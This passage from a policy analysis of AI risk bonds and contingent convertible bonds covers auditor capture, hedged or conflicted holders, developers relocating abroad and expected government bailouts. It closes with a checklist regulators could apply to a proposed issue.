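A surcharge that depends on an audit gives the developer a reason to want a lenient auditor. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can find one. The designers of AI risk bonds propose several remedies:

- A neutral body assigns auditors from an approved pool, in rotation.
- Auditors can't sell consulting to the companies they audit, and must disclose who funds them.
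- Auditors' fees don't depend on the result or on whether the bond sells.
- An oversight board re-examines some reports at random and penalises bias or incompetence.

There is good evidence that rules like these can work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants also polluted less, which is the most important result here.

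Auditing was easier in Gujarat because any competent engineer can repeat a measurement from a chimney, while experts disagree about what counts as a dangerous result in a test of an AI model. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. Rotation would soon bring the same one back, and its staff might hope to work for the developer one day. Even if a neutral body assigns the auditor, the developer still controls what the auditor sees, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face breach. The bond contract would therefore have to grant the auditor access to logs, staff and models before the sale.

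### Holders who don't mind losing

Market discipline depends on investors losing money when the developer is careless, but the bet against technology shares that Reti and Weil suggest can remove that loss. If the shares fell by 40% in a disaster, a $25 million bet would offset the loss of a $10 million bond. A fund hedged in this way has no reason to ask how the developer trains its models. The loss falls on whoever took the other side of the bet, who may not know the bond exists.

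After the 2008 crisis, American regulators made firms that package loans into securities keep at least 5% of the credit risk, and restricted them from hedging it. An AI bond could likewise require some buyers to hold an unhedged share. This would be hard to enforce, because a fund can bet against technology shares for many reasons besides hedging the bond.

Resale is less harmful. An investor who hears bad news can sell before the disaster, but the buyer will pay less, and everyone else can see the danger from the lower price. The lower price affects the developer only when it next has to borrow, which might be too late if the $40 billion of CoCos all matured at once after five years. If a fifth matured each year, the developer would have to sell $8 billion of new ones annually, and a 3-point rise in the interest rate would cost it an extra $240 million a year on each batch.

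The developer's own backers are the most problematic holders of its CoCos. Owning the developer's shares can cancel out a CoCo's penalty, as with the investor who held a tenth of each, and selling to the developer has a similar effect. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, or about $11 billion a year. Suppose Amazon keeps a tenth of that spending as profit and holds $1 billion of Anthropic's CoCos, which have a 1% yearly chance of total loss. It would expect to lose $10 million a year on the CoCos. If a safety pause led Anthropic to buy 1% less computing, Amazon would lose $11 million a year in profit, so it would do better to waive the surcharge than to insist on the pause.

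The same applies to the chip and computing suppliers that bought Anthropic shares privately at the listing, for a total of $26 billion according to The Tech Portal. A rule that barred only large shareholders from buying CoCos would miss some of them, so the rule should also cover major suppliers.

### Developers abroad and expected rescues

A developer in another country might not have to issue the instrument, and a stronger instrument gives developers more reason to move there. Nobody would move a laboratory to avoid an expected cost of $505 million, but many would to avoid one large enough to stop a $188 billion project. A cautious country could then lose the industry and still face the risk, since an engineered virus crosses borders wherever the model was trained. A developer that expects a foreign rival to release the same model may also conclude that its own restraint would achieve nothing.

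Under a law passed after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, most large ships must prove that they can pay for a spill before they use American ports, whatever flag they fly. A government could similarly require proof of cover from anyone who sells access to a frontier model in its market. That rule would apply to a foreign company with local customers, but not to one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

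Investors may also expect the government to bail them out. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the way a possible bailout limits what people think they can lose. If buyers of the $40 billion of CoCos thought there was a 50% chance that the government would step in before they lost anything, they would expect to lose $200 million a year instead of $400 million, and the instrument would have half the effect on price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that no government can credibly rule out a rescue in advance.

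If that is right, it is better to charge for the rescue than to deny it. The compulsory fee for government cover that Trout proposed in 2024 would do this, as long as it rose with each developer's risk. The blueprint contrasts the American nuclear programme, which has brought the government a modest net income, with the American terrorism programme, which is a plain subsidy. It cites evidence that the terrorism programme has encouraged risk-taking. A law could also state that CoCo holders lose everything before any public money arrives, but investors will believe it only if the wording would survive a legal challenge like the one Credit Suisse's bondholders brought.

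### A checklist for a proposed issue

A regulator could ask these questions of any developer that proposes to issue one of these instruments. An instrument that fails the first two would do little to change the developer's behavior even if it passed all the others, although it might still be worth having to compensate victims.

| Question | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| How far does it move the developer's break-even risk? | A $50.5 billion package moved it from 16.7% to 16.0% |
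| Does a bad audit cost more than a short delay? | A $4 million surcharge is about an hour of Anthropic's revenue |
| Does the price change with each major release? | A fixed payment cut the value of testing from $3 million to $0.5 million |
| Do existing shareholders lose when the trigger is met? | A CoCo write-down makes them richer |
| Would the trigger have fired in past incidents? | The World Bank's Ebola cover paid nothing in the next big epidemic |
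| Does it cover disasters that people survive? | A bond that fails only in an extinction costs almost nothing to issue |
| Does the money reach victims ahead of other creditors? | Anthropic's suppliers could claim up to $895 billion |
| Who assigns the auditor, and what can the auditor see? | Auditors in Gujarat passed polluting plants that paid them |
| May backers, suppliers or fully hedged funds buy it? | Amazon could gain more from growth than it lost on the debt |
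| Can the developer repay early, or use a subsidiary or a foreign company to avoid it? | Issuers of sustainability-linked bonds kept the right to repay early |
| Does the law already say who loses, and what the state will charge for a rescue? | Switzerland wrote its rule on the day it was needed |
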